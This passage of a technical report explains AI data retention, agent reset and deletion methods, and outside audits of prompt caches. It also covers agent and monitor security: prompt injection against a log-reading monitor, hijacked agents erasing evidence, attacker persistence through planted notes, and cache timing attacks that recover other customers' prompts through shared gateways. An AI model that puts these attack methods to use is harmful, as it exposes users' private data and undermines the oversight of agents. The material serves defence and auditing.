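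Customer-held logs should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's login details, because the bank wants to catch the thief. They are a weaker defence if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker would then receive the alerts and control the evidence. Accounts of Anthropic's plan differ on how much control customers get. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers can apply their own retention policies, while *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* predicts that the 30-day requirement will remain.

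### What "zero" leaves out

Even for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as apparent child sexual abuse material and has people review them, because US law requires the company to report such material.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. It then has two alternatives:

- Under "Private Retention", it keeps content in encrypted logs that nobody reviews unless the law requires it.
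- Under "Safety Retention", for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and people may read it.

Other exceptions depend on what the customer uses, since some endpoints and all outside tools store data under their own rules, as described earlier.

Willing advises buyers to ask about metadata and safety signals as well as prompts. This matters because OpenAI's rules on where it stores data separate customer content from "system data", which includes billing information, usage statistics and the schemas for structured output. A schema lists the fields a developer wants in each answer. A field called "clinic_name" in the travel app's schema would reveal something about the app's users, even though the schema contained none of their messages.

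### Does a prompt cache count as retention?

Providers disagree about whether an automatic prompt cache breaks a promise of zero retention. In *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?*, Clark (2025) explains that Google treated such a cache as retention and argues that this was too strict. Clark's company, OpenRouter, passes developers' requests to many model providers and had to decide which providers to label as zero retention.

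Clark's case rests on what the cache contains and how long it lasts. According to Clark, the large cloud companies confirmed that when they move a cache to solid-state drives, they store only vectors and a hash for finding them, not text or tokens. The drives sit beside the GPUs, usually hold encrypted data, and keep it only briefly. Clark also doubts that customers who ask for zero retention want to lose the savings from caching.

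These facts make a leak less likely, but the cache still holds data. Clark concedes that recent research has challenged the belief that nobody can turn the vectors back into text. The hash is also a weakness, because anyone who can read it and knows how the server computes it could use it to check a guess about the prompt.

Whether an exact prefix cache counts as retained data depends on the observer. Someone who sees only the model's answers can't detect the cache, but an intruder who copies the drives can obtain any customer data in it that hasn't expired. OpenAI lists the cache among the limits on zero retention, which is sensible because customers can then decide whether they object to it, however "retention" is defined.

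### Courts and the right to erasure

A court can stop a deletion that both the user and the provider want. In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased. If the traveller had deleted her chat that June, it would have disappeared from her screen while OpenAI kept a copy.

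The duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025, but the dispute over stored ones continued. OpenAI also had to hand over 20 million user chats in the case, according to the LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed whether a suit against the AI provider could extend to the logs that customers now hold for monitoring, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

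An operator that promises deletion within 30 days therefore has to make an exception for legal orders. It should also keep a list of the deletions that an order has suspended, so it can carry them out when the order ends.

The European right to erasure has exceptions of its own. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data as far as it needs them for:

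- freedom of expression and information;
- a legal obligation, a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority;
- public health;
- archiving, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair that work;
- legal claims.

The legal obligation must come from the law of the European Union or a member state. An American court order does not meet that condition by itself, so a company would probably have to rely on the exception for legal claims.

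Safety monitoring is not on the list. A provider that wants to keep an abuse log after an erasure request can argue that it still needs the data for the purpose it was originally collected for, or that it has overriding legitimate grounds. Either argument is easier to make for a flagged conversation than for large numbers of ordinary ones.

Article 18 provides an option between use and erasure. In certain situations, a person can have their data "restricted", which means the organisation may store the data but otherwise use it only for a few purposes, such as legal claims.

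### A log that sessions cannot read

Engineers can build something similar. Split the service's stored state *S* into working state *M*, which includes memories and caches, and a log *L*. In the earlier notation:

*x*ₜ = *g*(*u*ₜ, *M*ₜ)
*M*ₜ₊₁ = *h*(*M*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *y*ₜ)
*L*ₜ₊₁ = *L*ₜ with (*u*ₜ, *y*ₜ) added at the end

The log grows with every turn, but neither the prompt nor the working state depends on it. A reset can clear *M* and leave *L* alone, and later answers will be the same as if the log were empty. That is enough for a researcher repeating a test, but to protect the traveller, the operator also needs to encrypt the log and delete it on a fixed date, because an intruder could still read it.

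Agents can break this separation. A coding agent that can run commands may be able to open transcripts stored on the same laptop. A customer that keeps its own monitoring logs runs a similar risk if it stores them in the cloud account where its agents work. The agents' credentials should let them add entries but not read, change or delete any, since a hijacked agent could otherwise erase the evidence against its attacker.

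Training a later model on the log would also break the separation, this time through the weights.

The monitor also needs protection, because it is often a language model and the log it reads may contain a prompt injection. If the monitor can only choose from a fixed list of categories and severities, an injection could make it choose the wrong one but could not pass a message to other systems.

### When the log changes the service

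A provider keeps an abuse log so that it can act on it, and its actions affect later service. It may ban an account, give it a risk score that makes filters stricter, or send its requests to a weaker model. Let *a*ₜ be the account's status, which the provider works out from the log by some rule *E*:

*a*ₜ = *E*(*L*ₜ)
*y*ₜ = *f*(*θ*(*a*ₜ), *x*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

The status can now determine which weights *θ* produce the answer, so the log is no longer one-way. Safety routing already happens within conversations. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends messages showing signs of acute distress to a different model. If a provider instead chose the model based on last month's conversations, the router would be relying on state that survives a new chat. ChatGPT's temporary chats come close to this, since they may use limited safety context from earlier conversations.

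Zero retention does not prevent it either. Anthropic still applies its enforcement systems to all traffic under the temporary arrangement, and OpenAI can use alerts from Private Safety Processing to decide whether to act against a customer.

Clearing the status with everything else would make enforcement pointless, because a best-of-N attacker could reset after every attempt. The operator can instead name the status as an exception, like the travel app's loyalty points, and promise a clean slate only between histories that leave it the same:

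*d*(Obs(*q* | *h*, *R*), Obs(*q* | *h*′, *R*)) ≤ *e* whenever *a*(*h*) = *a*(*h*′)

This guarantee covers more pairs of histories when the status has few possible values. If an account can only be normal, restricted or banned, most ordinary histories end in "normal", so the guarantee covers any two of them. A risk score with a thousand levels could differ after almost every conversation, and the guarantee would then cover very few pairs. The score could also reveal up to about 10 bits about the account's past each time somebody learned it, compared with 1.6 bits for three statuses.

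Researchers can get wrong results if they overlook the account's status. Suppose a team tests how often a model completes simulated cyberattacks, and the provider flags the account after 40 of 100 runs and sends the rest to a weaker model. If the first model succeeds 80% of the time and the second 50%, the team will measure a success rate of 62%. Starting each run in a fresh container would not help. The team has to record which model answered each request, or agree with the provider beforehand that the tests will not change the account's status.

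Some exceptions protect the person who asks for the reset. If the traveller has opted out of training or withdrawn an agent's access to her email, clearing those settings would leave her worse off. The operator should also keep its list of deletion requests, so that it can delete the same data again if it has to restore a backup.

A mistaken flag is harder to deal with. If a monitor wrongly flags the traveller's questions about her medication and restricts her account, deleting the chat may remove the evidence she needs for an appeal while the restriction stays. Business customers who use Private Safety Processing have a similar problem, since they have to contest a decision with information from their own systems. An operator could avoid this by giving each restriction an end date, keeping the evidence behind it until the restriction ends, and warning users before they delete a chat that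 an appeal might depend on.

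## How can a reset be carried out, and what does it cost?

The simplest way to reset an agent is to replace it with a trusted copy. This also discards everything useful the agent has learned, so researchers have developed two narrower methods. One recomputes only what happened after the unwanted item arrived. The other encrypts memories so that changing one key makes the item, and everything the system wrote based on it, unreadable.

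### Rebuilding from a trusted image

Some services already start a fresh machine for every session. Amazon's AgentCore, for example, runs each session in its own microVM, a small virtual machine. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the service by default shuts this machine down after 15 minutes without activity or 8 hours in total, and clears its memory.

A new machine can still start with old files. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) describes an optional folder that remains after the machine shuts down, for up to 14 days without use. If a customer resumes a session under the same identifier, a new microVM opens the old folder, including installed packages and git history. A separate memory service can keep conversations and preferences for longer. A researcher who wants independent test runs therefore needs a new machine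 and a new session identifier for each run, with no shared memory.

Other systems save checkpoints, which here are copies of a running agent's state, not of a model's weights. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 such systems in *Safe to Resume?* and found three levels of coverage.

| Level | Example | What a rollback restores | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | Files and running programs |
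| Project folder | Cline | Project files, the task history, or both | Running programs, installed software, other files |
| Whole machine | E2B | Files, memory and running programs | Outside services |

No level of reset undoes sent emails, payments or changes to other companies' databases. A rollback can also leave the system with parts from different times. For example, if it restores yesterday's files but keeps the agent's note that the files passed today's test, the agent will treat untested files as tested.

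Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) recommends treating the agent's machine as disposable, reinstalling it regularly and rebuilding it at once if the agent behaves oddly. After an attack, the team also has to decide what to copy back onto the new machine. OpenClaw users can back up either the agent's working folder or its entire directory. Backing up the entire directory makes restoring easier, but the backup includes login tokens, which an attacker may already have copied. The working folder contains no credentials, but it could contain a note planted by the attacker.

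Attackers can also keep their access without leaving anything on the machine. For example, Microsoft lists new OAuth consents, which let an app use someone's account, among the changes that can outlast an attack. The account provider stores these consents, so the team has to revoke them there. External caches also survive a restart. Removing behaviour trained into the weights requires going back to an earlier model checkpoint.

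A rebuild can destroy the evidence of how an attack happened. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) recommends copying the vector database, the model weights and other evidence before containing the incident. The team would clear the agent's memory, remove poisoned data and recompute the embeddings only afterwards.

The main drawback of restoring a saved image is that the agent loses everything it has gained since the team saved it. The less certain the team is about when the attack began, the older the image it needs and the more the agent loses.

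### Replaying only what came later

A narrower reset keeps the agent's history up to the point where the unwanted item arrived. *Forgetting Without Restarting* calls this method selective replay and describes a running agent as a series of steps:

*R*ᵢ = *F*(*R*ᵢ₋₁, *o*ᵢ; *θ*), for *i* = 1, …, *T*

*R*ᵢ is the agent's whole running state after step *i*, including its plans, working memory and KV cache. The input *o*ᵢ is whatever arrives at that step, such as a user's message, a tool result or a stored memory. *F* covers both the model, with weights *θ*, and the software around it.

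Suppose an item *z* first arrives at step *t*. A hypothetical twin agent, with states *R*′ᵢ, starts in the same state as the real agent and receives the same inputs, except that *z* is missing from *o*ₜ. The reset should turn the real agent's final state, *R*_T, into the twin's, *R*′_T.

Before step *t*, the two agents have the same starting state and the same inputs, so their states are identical. The operator can keep all state from before step *t* and can restore the KV cache just by truncating it there.

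From step *t* onward, every step takes the whole previous state as input, including whatever *z* has changed. If the operator can't tell which parts of that state affected a result, it can't certify that any later summary or plan is free of *z*, so it has to discard the later states and rerun the steps without *z*.

This also gives the minimum cost. In the worst case, every stored state from step *t* onward differs from the twin's, so the last usable one is *R*ₜ₋₁. Each run of *F* advances the agent by one step, so reaching *R*′_T takes at least:

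*T* − (*t* − 1) = *T* − *t* + 1 steps

Selective replay recomputes every step from the one where the item arrived to the end of the session. In a 50-step session, if the item arrived at step 41, the operator recomputes 10 steps instead of 50. If it arrived at step 2, the operator recomputes 49. If the item is equally likely to arrive at any step, the average is 25.5 steps, or about half the session.

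The number of tokens can fall further than the number of steps. Some later steps may be unrelated to *z*, such as loading a document the agent never used. Their text would be the same for the twin, so the server can process it in one prefill instead of generating it again token by token. In a test where half the later turns were unrelated to the item, selective replay recomputed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for a full reset.

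Without the new method, an ordinary prefix cache achieved about 94% of that reduction, bringing the full reset down to 202 tokens. The rest depended on knowing which later turns were unrelated to the item. The experiment supplied this information, but a real service might not have it. When every later turn depended on the item, selective replay required as many tokens as a full reset with a prefix cache.

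### What the shortcuts left behind

*Forgetting Without Restarting* compared selective replay with several easier methods in 280 test sessions. In each session, an item arrived through a memory or a tool result, and a small open model then used it in answers, summaries or plans. The first results column below shows how often the item reappeared during a later task, for each of three test sets. The second gives the range when the researchers tried six ways of getting the model to reveal the item, in 30 sessions per set.

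| Method | Item reappeared during a task | Item reappeared under six probes | Agent followed a revoked preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86%, 100%, 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the memory record | 86%, 100%, 97% | Not reported | 100% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38%, 72%, 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove the source text only | 84%, 94%, 39% | 73–97% | 80% |
| Redact known wording everywhere and rebuild | 0%, 0%, 0% | Not reported | 100% |
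| Selective replay | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Full reset | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 32% |

Deleting the memory record changed nothing because the item was still in the open session. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a user deletes a memory and then starts a new chat. Telling the agent to forget seemed to work perfectly in the third test set only because the task there never required the item. One of the six probes asked the agent what it had been told to forget.

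The last column comes from a separate test in which the agent chose between two similar providers. The user had ruled one out and later revoked that preference. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided this provider 32% of the time, so 32% is the target. After the researchers removed the source text, the agent avoided the provider 80% of the time without ever mentioning the reason.

Redacting known wording failed because the model had paraphrased the preference in its own summary. When the researchers also redacted the excluded brand's name, the rate fell to 35%. A user who wants a preference forgotten is unlikely to know every phrase the model has used for it.

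The researchers also tried cutting only the item's own vectors out of the KV cache. The item still reappeared in up to 93% of sessions, because the model had computed the surrounding vectors while the item was present. The agent's tool calls also differed more from the twin's than they did when nothing was removed.

Selective replay matched the full reset perfectly, as the proof guarantees under the method's assumptions. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the software worked in conditions where those assumptions held.

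### When replay gives the wrong state

The proof assumes that the same state and input always produce the same result, which is not always true of hosted models. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) notes that rounding differences on GPUs can change a model's text even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. This matters little for a clean slate, because the definition only requires the distributions to match, and replay still produces one of the histories the twin could have had, with the right probability.

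Human replies cause a more serious problem. Suppose the traveller named her clinic at step 41, the assistant suggested three hotels, and she answered, "The second one, so I can walk there after treatment." Without the clinic, the assistant might have suggested different hotels, and she would have written something else. Replay can only reuse her original answer, which no longer fits the conversation and still mentions her treatment. *Forgetting Without Restarting* acknowledges that its guarantee does not cover human messages that would have been different.

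The proof also fails when the system has acted on the outside world. Suppose the assistant booked the second hotel at step 45. If replay makes another booking, the traveller will have two. If the software blocks the repeat booking without notifying the assistant, the assistant will not know that a real booking exists. If the software gives the assistant a record of the first booking, the hotel's address becomes a clue to the clinic. The twin's state is then the wrong target, because that booking does not exist in the twin's world.

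Selective replay is meant to prevent repeated actions by recognising calls the agent has already made and simulating them. Recognising them can be difficult because a restored agent may word the same request differently. Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a point before it had taken an action. In all ten trials, the agent repeated the action, and the simulated outside service accepted the repeat as new. This never happened in ten runs without a restore. None of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed guaranteed that an action would happen only once.

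The operator can deal with completed actions before starting the replay. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that links each action to the beliefs behind it. If somebody withdraws a belief, the system marks reversible actions for cancellation and records irreversible ones as leaked. It does not cancel anything itself, so somebody still has to do that, for example by contacting a hotel to cancel a booking.

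### Repairing a memory store

For replay, the operator also needs to know when the item first arrived. If the records give step 41 but a tool result had already contained the clinic's name at step 12, the supposedly clean history still includes it. Within one session, the point of first arrival may be the only record the operator needs, since they recompute everything after it. Replaying months of conversations would take too much work, so for a long-term memory store the operator has to pick out the affected memories, which requires more complete records.

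*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of repair. The system first takes the deleted item and all its recorded descendants out of service. It then rebuilds the descendants that the remaining material can support. A rebuilt memory returns to service only if it passes a set of checks and every rebuilt memory it depends on has also passed.

With complete records, the researchers' system left none of the affected memories available. Six existing memory systems, which do not follow chains of recorded links, left 69.8% to 94.3% available. But when the researchers removed 1% of the links at random, their own system left 17.7% available, and when they removed 5%, it left 61.8%. One missing link can hide a summary from the reset, along with everything the system later wrote from that summary.

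Ding and colleagues point out that when a system condenses memories into summaries without recording the sources, it loses the links that a later deletion would need to follow.

Zhao and colleagues limit the work by rebuilding only the set of memories that maximises the sum of *w* − *λc*, where *w* is a memory's value and *c* is the cost of rebuilding it. The operator sets *λ*, and a higher value means fewer repairs. This method recovered 91.1% to 94.3% of what a full repair recovered, for 57% to 76% of the cost. After deletions, however, a full repair restored only 24.6% of the repairable memories in one benchmark and 5.5% in the other. In the second benchmark, most of the lost memories needed the deleted text.

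### Making every copy unreadable at once

Replay and repair do not reach copies in old backups or unused disk space. Encryption can protect against these copies, because destroying a key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable. But a model may copy a secret into a summary encrypted with a different key, and that summary would remain readable. Giving each period its own key, as Chakraborttii and colleagues proposed for deleted vectors, has the same problem.

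Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, close this gap by making the keys follow the lineage. Their system, LinEra, computes the key of an original message *s* and of a derived memory *d* as follows:

*k*ₛ = *P*(*K*, *s*)
*k*_d = *H*(*k*₁, …, *k*ₘ, *P*(*K*, *d*))

*K* is a master key, and *P* uses it to produce a separate value for each item's identifier. The keys *k*₁ to *k*ₘ belong to the items that the memory came from, and *H* mixes them irreversibly. If the traveller's message went into a summary and the summary into a profile, the profile's key depends on the summary's key, which depends on the message's. Without the message's key, nobody can compute the other two.

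To forget the message, the system punctures the master key, replacing it with a key that can still produce the value for every identifier except the message's. The master key is at the top of a binary tree. A one-way function turns the value at each node into two new values, one to the left (0) and one to the right (1).

In a small tree with three levels and eight identifiers, the system computes the value for 101 by going right, left and right. To puncture 101, it keeps the values at 0, 11 and 100 and erases the master key and everything else on the path to 101. Four identifiers lie below 0, two lie below 11, and 100 is itself an identifier, so the system can still compute the values for the other seven. It can't recover the value for 101 because the function can't be inverted. LinEra's real tree has 32 levels, so each deletion adds at most 32 values, or about 1.3 kilobytes.

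The system can make the summary and the profile unreadable without finding them, as long as it recorded their sources correctly when the model wrote them. LinEra counts everything in the model's prompt as a source, much like Ohrimenko's dependence set.

### How well the keys protected secrets

Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B write the memories. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and gave a simulated attacker every file and the current keys.

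| Deletion method | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each item | 67 |
| A separate key for each period | 67 |
| LinEra, with three likely sources per memory | 13 |
| LinEra, with the whole prompt as the source | 0 |

A secret counted as recovered even if the attacker learned only its topic, for example that the user had a door code. With a separate key for each item, 60 of the 67 secrets were recovered exactly, and all 67 came from text the model had written. The 13 leaks in the fourth row show why it is risky to guess which parts of the prompt the model used. None of them was exact, but a topic such as cancer treatment may be what the user wanted to hide.

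The mathematical proof is stronger evidence than zero leaks in 71 attempts, because it holds whatever the model writes, provided the encryption is sound and the records include the whole prompt. The guarantee does not cover text in the machine's working memory at the moment of deletion, copies somebody made earlier, or facts the user repeated in another message. The attacker can still see how many memories the system made from the deleted message, because LinEra stores the lineage unencrypted.

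The operator must also erase the old master key completely. If a backup includes it, anyone with that backup can read the deleted messages. The operator could keep the key in a hardware security module, a device designed to protect keys, and leave it out of ordinary backups. Erasing that single key is then a smaller problem than erasing many scattered copies.

Restoring an old backup then leaves deleted messages unreadable, because the current key can't decrypt them. After many deletions, LinEra re-encrypts the surviving memories under a new master key to save space. The new key can't decrypt earlier backups, so the operator needs to make a new backup straight afterwards.

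The computation itself takes little time. In a store of a million items, a typical deletion took about 9 milliseconds and re-encrypting everything took about a minute.

### The cost of memories with many sources

LinEra's main cost is the loss of memories the user wanted to keep. If a summary draws on 100 messages and the user deletes one, the summary becomes unreadable even if it never mentioned that message. Suppose each memory has *f* original messages among its direct and indirect sources, and users delete a random share *p* of all messages. A memory survives only if none of its sources is deleted, so the expected share that survives is:

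(1 − *p*)^*f*

With *p* = 1% and *f* = 130, the fraction of memories that survive is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%, so deleting one message in a hundred destroys about 73% of them. With *f* = 4, it destroys only about 4%.

Ameur and colleagues measured almost the same contrast. One version of their system summarised whole sessions and added earlier summaries to the prompt. The other extracted facts from four messages at a time without reading earlier memories. The last three columns show how much the assistant's answers overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, only for questions whose supporting messages survived.

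| How the model wrote memories | Average sources | Destroyed when users delete 1% | Score before | Score after | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 181.5 | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Four messages at a time | 3.8 | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

Putting the average of 181.5 into the formula gives 84%, not 73%. Memories differ in how many sources they have, and those with few sources survive much more often than the average suggests. Applying the formula to each memory separately predicts 77.2%, close to the measured figure.

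Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages restored the quality of the answers. In the version that summarises whole sessions, this meant summarising 169 sessions again, which took 19 minutes on one GPU. The version that summarises messages in groups of four had to redo only 57 groups.

The system that processed sessions in small pieces also gave better answers before any deletion, but this advantage may not hold for stronger models. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, and a better one might lose less when it summarises a long session. Small pieces made exact copying more common, with 68 of the 71 secrets reaching a memory word for word, compared with 60 for whole sessions. Using small pieces makes deletion easier only if the system also tracks where each memory came from.

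The formula assumes that deletions are scattered at random, so it may overstate the damage in practice. Deleting a chat of 20 consecutive messages affects only five or six groups of four, while deleting 20 messages scattered across a year could affect 20 groups.

### Which method suits which promise?

The table applies the three methods to the four promises defined earlier.

| Promise | Full rebuild | Selective replay | Keys that follow lineage |
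|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes erased | Only if the operator also clears old disks and backups | No, the original item can remain in logs | Copies remain but are unreadable once the old master key is gone |
| One item forgotten | No, everything since the image is lost | Yes, if the later inputs would have been the same | Yes for stored memories, after rewriting those lost with it |
| Sessions independent | Yes, if no storage or memory carries over | Possible, but a new session is simpler | No, sessions can still share other memories |
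| Return to a known good state | Yes, if the image is clean and the team revokes outside access | Only if the team finds everything the attacker planted | Only if the team finds the planted text, and after it has copied the evidence |

These methods can be combined. The travel app could use replay to clean the traveller's open session and puncture the key of her original message to make the stored copies unreadable. A security team that doesn't know what an attacker planted should choose the rebuild, since the other two methods require the team to identify what to remove.

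Developers can reduce the work a reset takes by deciding early how much each memory may depend on. If an assistant has taken 1,000 steps in one continuous history, removing an item that arrived at a random step would require replaying about 500 steps on average. If developers divide the same work into 20 sessions of 50 steps that share nothing, the average falls to 25.5 steps.

If sessions were completely separate, the assistant couldn't use anything it learned in earlier ones. Instead, the app could save small facts separately and combine them only when a question requires it. To plan the trip, the assistant could look up both the traveller's appointment and her preference for quiet hotels without saving a new summary that contains both. If she later deletes the appointment, the hotel preference remains and no summary needs rewriting.

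## What can tests from outside the system show?

A customer who asks for a reset usually can't inspect the provider's caches, memory store or disks, but can send requests and study the replies. A fast reply may mean that a prompt is still in a cache, and a reply that includes information from before the reset may mean that a memory or summary has survived.

### How a delay reveals a cached prompt

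A server skips the prefill for a cached prefix, so the first token arrives sooner. An outsider can measure this by limiting the answer to one token, so that the whole response time is the wait for that token.

A single fast reply is weak evidence of caching, because network delays and server load vary. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore compared two sets of 250 response times. Each prompt had 5,000 random letters, so two prompts would practically never match by accident. For the first set, they sent a new prompt each time, which no cache could contain. For the second, a "victim" account sent a prompt, and then an "attacker" account sent one with the same first 95% and timed the reply.

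If the attacker's account gets no help from the cache, both sets of times come from the same distribution. The researchers checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let *F*_hit(*t*) be the share of possibly cached replies that arrive within time *t*, and *F*_miss(*t*) the same share for new prompts. The test measures the largest gap between them:

*D* = max over *t* of (*F*_hit(*t*) − *F*_miss(*t*))

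If 70% of the possibly cached replies arrive within 100 milliseconds but only 20% of the others do, *D* is at least 0.5. With *n* times in each set, the chance of seeing a gap this large without any caching is roughly:

*p* ≈ exp(−*nD*²)

Gu and colleagues required *p* to be below 10⁻⁸. With *n* = 250, that means a gap of at least about 27 percentage points. This strict threshold makes false alarms extremely unlikely, but it can also cause the test to miss a shared cache. Suppose a service spreads requests over many servers, and only 10% of the attacker's prompts reach one that has the victim's vectors. Then *D* can't exceed 0.1, apart from sampling noise, and the test probably won't detect the cache.

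This nearly happened with an embedding model from OpenAI. The test detected sharing between accounts when the victim had sent each prompt 25 times, but not when the victim had sent it once or five times. In one series of 25 identical requests, only six replies were fast, and the first of these was the tenth reply. The embeddings in the fast replies also usually differed from those in the slow ones, by about 0.0001 or less in each coordinate. Gu and colleagues suspect that the server stored the cached vectors with less precision. An observer could then detect the cache from the output as well as the delay.

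### What the 2024 audit found

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers and detected caching at eight. One customer's prompt could speed up the reply to an unrelated customer at seven of them: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI, this affected only the embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches within an organisation but not between organisations, as both companies' documentation stated. Each test of a chat model cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

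A fast reply does not reveal who sent the earlier prompt, and the attacker must already know how that prompt begins. The researchers tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time but could not do it in practice, because they could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. Each guess also entered the cache, so repeating it would produce a fast reply even if the victim had never sent that text.

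The researchers reported the results to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing them. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper came out.

### Gateways that pool their customers

Separate caches for each organisation do not help if thousands of people use the same organisation's account. This can happen with a gateway such as OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests to model providers under its own credentials.

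Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested OpenRouter with three providers in late 2025. The table covers tests in which victim and attacker had different accounts.

| Provider | Contacted directly | Through OpenRouter, with its credentials | Through OpenRouter, with customers' own provider keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Reported cache hits in 100% of tests | No sharing detected |
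| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Clear timing difference | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Reported cache hits in 4.8% of requests | No sharing detected |

Fahey's rule for a positive result required cache hits in more than half of the requests, and the OpenAI figure falls short of that. Fahey still counts it as a leak, which is reasonable because long random prompts should never match by chance.

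The "reported" hits come from the count of input tokens read from the server's cache, which many providers return with each answer. Timing alone would not have revealed the sharing at Groq and OpenAI. In one direct test, Groq's cached replies were slower on average than its uncached ones (0.77 seconds against 0.46), although the reported counts showed that the cache was working.

Fahey told OpenRouter about the problem in November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper in December. The company asked for access to the code, and Fahey invited its team to view it but received no response.

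In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a gateway stops tracking which account sent a request. They used reported token counts because response times in an earlier set of 380 measurements separated cached from uncached prompts barely better than chance. Their test takes four requests: Alice's account sends a new random prompt, Bob's account sends the same prompt, Alice's account repeats it, and Bob's account sends an unrelated one.

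| Cached tokens in the four replies | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0, *h*, *h*, 0 | Bob's request read what Alice's had stored |
| 0, 0, *h*, 0 | Alice's prompt was in a cache, but Bob's request did not read it |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Inconclusive, because the prompt may never have entered a cache |

Alice's repeat is essential. Without it, a tester could mistake a cache that failed to store anything for one that keeps customers apart.

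The researchers set up five open-source gateways, each with two customers behind one provider account. All five let one customer read the other's cache entries with both OpenAI and Anthropic models. None gave customers separate provider credentials by default.

Tests on OpenRouter covered 28 model listings that appeared in its popularity rankings in late July 2026. Twelve had at least one route on which accounts shared a cache, one tested negative, 11 were inconclusive and four remained untested. Those 12 made up 33.7% of the token traffic for the 28 listings, but one listing can cover several routes, so this figure is not the share of requests that were exposed. The results show that sharing was still possible more than eight months after Fahey's first report.

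Gateways have limited ways to fix this. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and a gateway can't create extra organisations itself. Anthropic's direct API separates them by workspace but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation, so a gateway with one organisation and more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace. Giving each customer a different `prompt_cache_key` may help, but Fahey points out that this setting only influences which server handles a request, and two customers can still reach the same server.

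Sun and colleagues also recovered text they had not known in advance, which Gu and colleagues could not do. The target was a sequence of eight words, each chosen from the same four options, giving 65,536 possible sequences. To avoid confusing their own guesses with the victim's text, they compared each guess with a matching context the victim had never used, then repeated the procedure without the victim. They identified all eight words with 258 requests. Two attempts with eight options per word ended early because one reply in each missed the cache. The attack is therefore possible under favourable conditions, but nobody has shown that it works on ordinary private text at a live gateway.

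### What a negative timing result means

Timing tests work best on a quiet server. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured how quickly the signal weakens on a vLLM server that real people were using at the time. The measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average cached and uncached times divided by their typical spread:

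*d* = (mean uncached time − mean cached time) / standard deviation

With no extra load, *d* averaged 0.78. It fell to 0.21 when two simulated clients kept sending requests, and adding more clients did not clearly change it further. The server's counters recorded cache hits throughout, so the cache was still working, but its effect was harder to detect.

The number of measurements a tester needs grows with 1/*d*². By a standard formula, a tester comparing averages needs about 26 measurements per set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference when *d* is 0.78, and about 350 when it is 0.21. Measuring at night could therefore be more useful than measuring more often by day.

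In another of Abu Bakar's experiments, a cached reply was faster than an uncached one in 65% of comparisons without added load. The figure fell to 53% when simulated requests overlapped with the test about 61% of the time, and rose to 57% when they overlapped almost constantly. Irregular bursts of traffic seem to disturb the signal more than steady traffic does. The drop also appeared on a two-GPU vLLM system, but results for the inference server SGLang were inconclusive.

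A timing test can find no difference for many reasons other than separate caches. The entry may have expired, the second request may have gone to another server, or the provider may delay cached replies on purpose. Gu and colleagues found no timing difference at DeepSeek in 2024, although DeepSeek's token counts showed that their prompts had hit the cache.

A tester can rule out some of these causes by first checking that an account can speed up its own later requests. If it can, but a second account tested at the same time gets no speedup, the caches are probably separate. This evidence is stronger with more attempts. When Sun and colleagues gave both OpenRouter accounts their own provider keys, they saw no sharing in five trials, but the 95% interval for the true sharing rate runs from zero to 52%.

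A customer could test a reset with the same method by sending many random prompts, resetting the system, and sending each prompt once more. For comparison, the customer would repeat this with a second group of prompts but skip the reset. Each prompt can be tested only once, because resending it puts it back in the cache. If the replies after the reset were faster than replies to new prompts, that would show that the cache had survived. Slow replies would not show whether logs, memories or backups had survived, because these have no effect on the delay.

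### Planting a canary

A tester can check whether a memory or summary still affects answers by using a canary, a unique made-up string that proves a leak if it comes back after the reset. For example, Ameur and colleagues had users mention a new door code, 28352, and a building manager named Thalwyndor. A model would produce the code by chance only once in 100,000 tries, and would hardly ever produce both.

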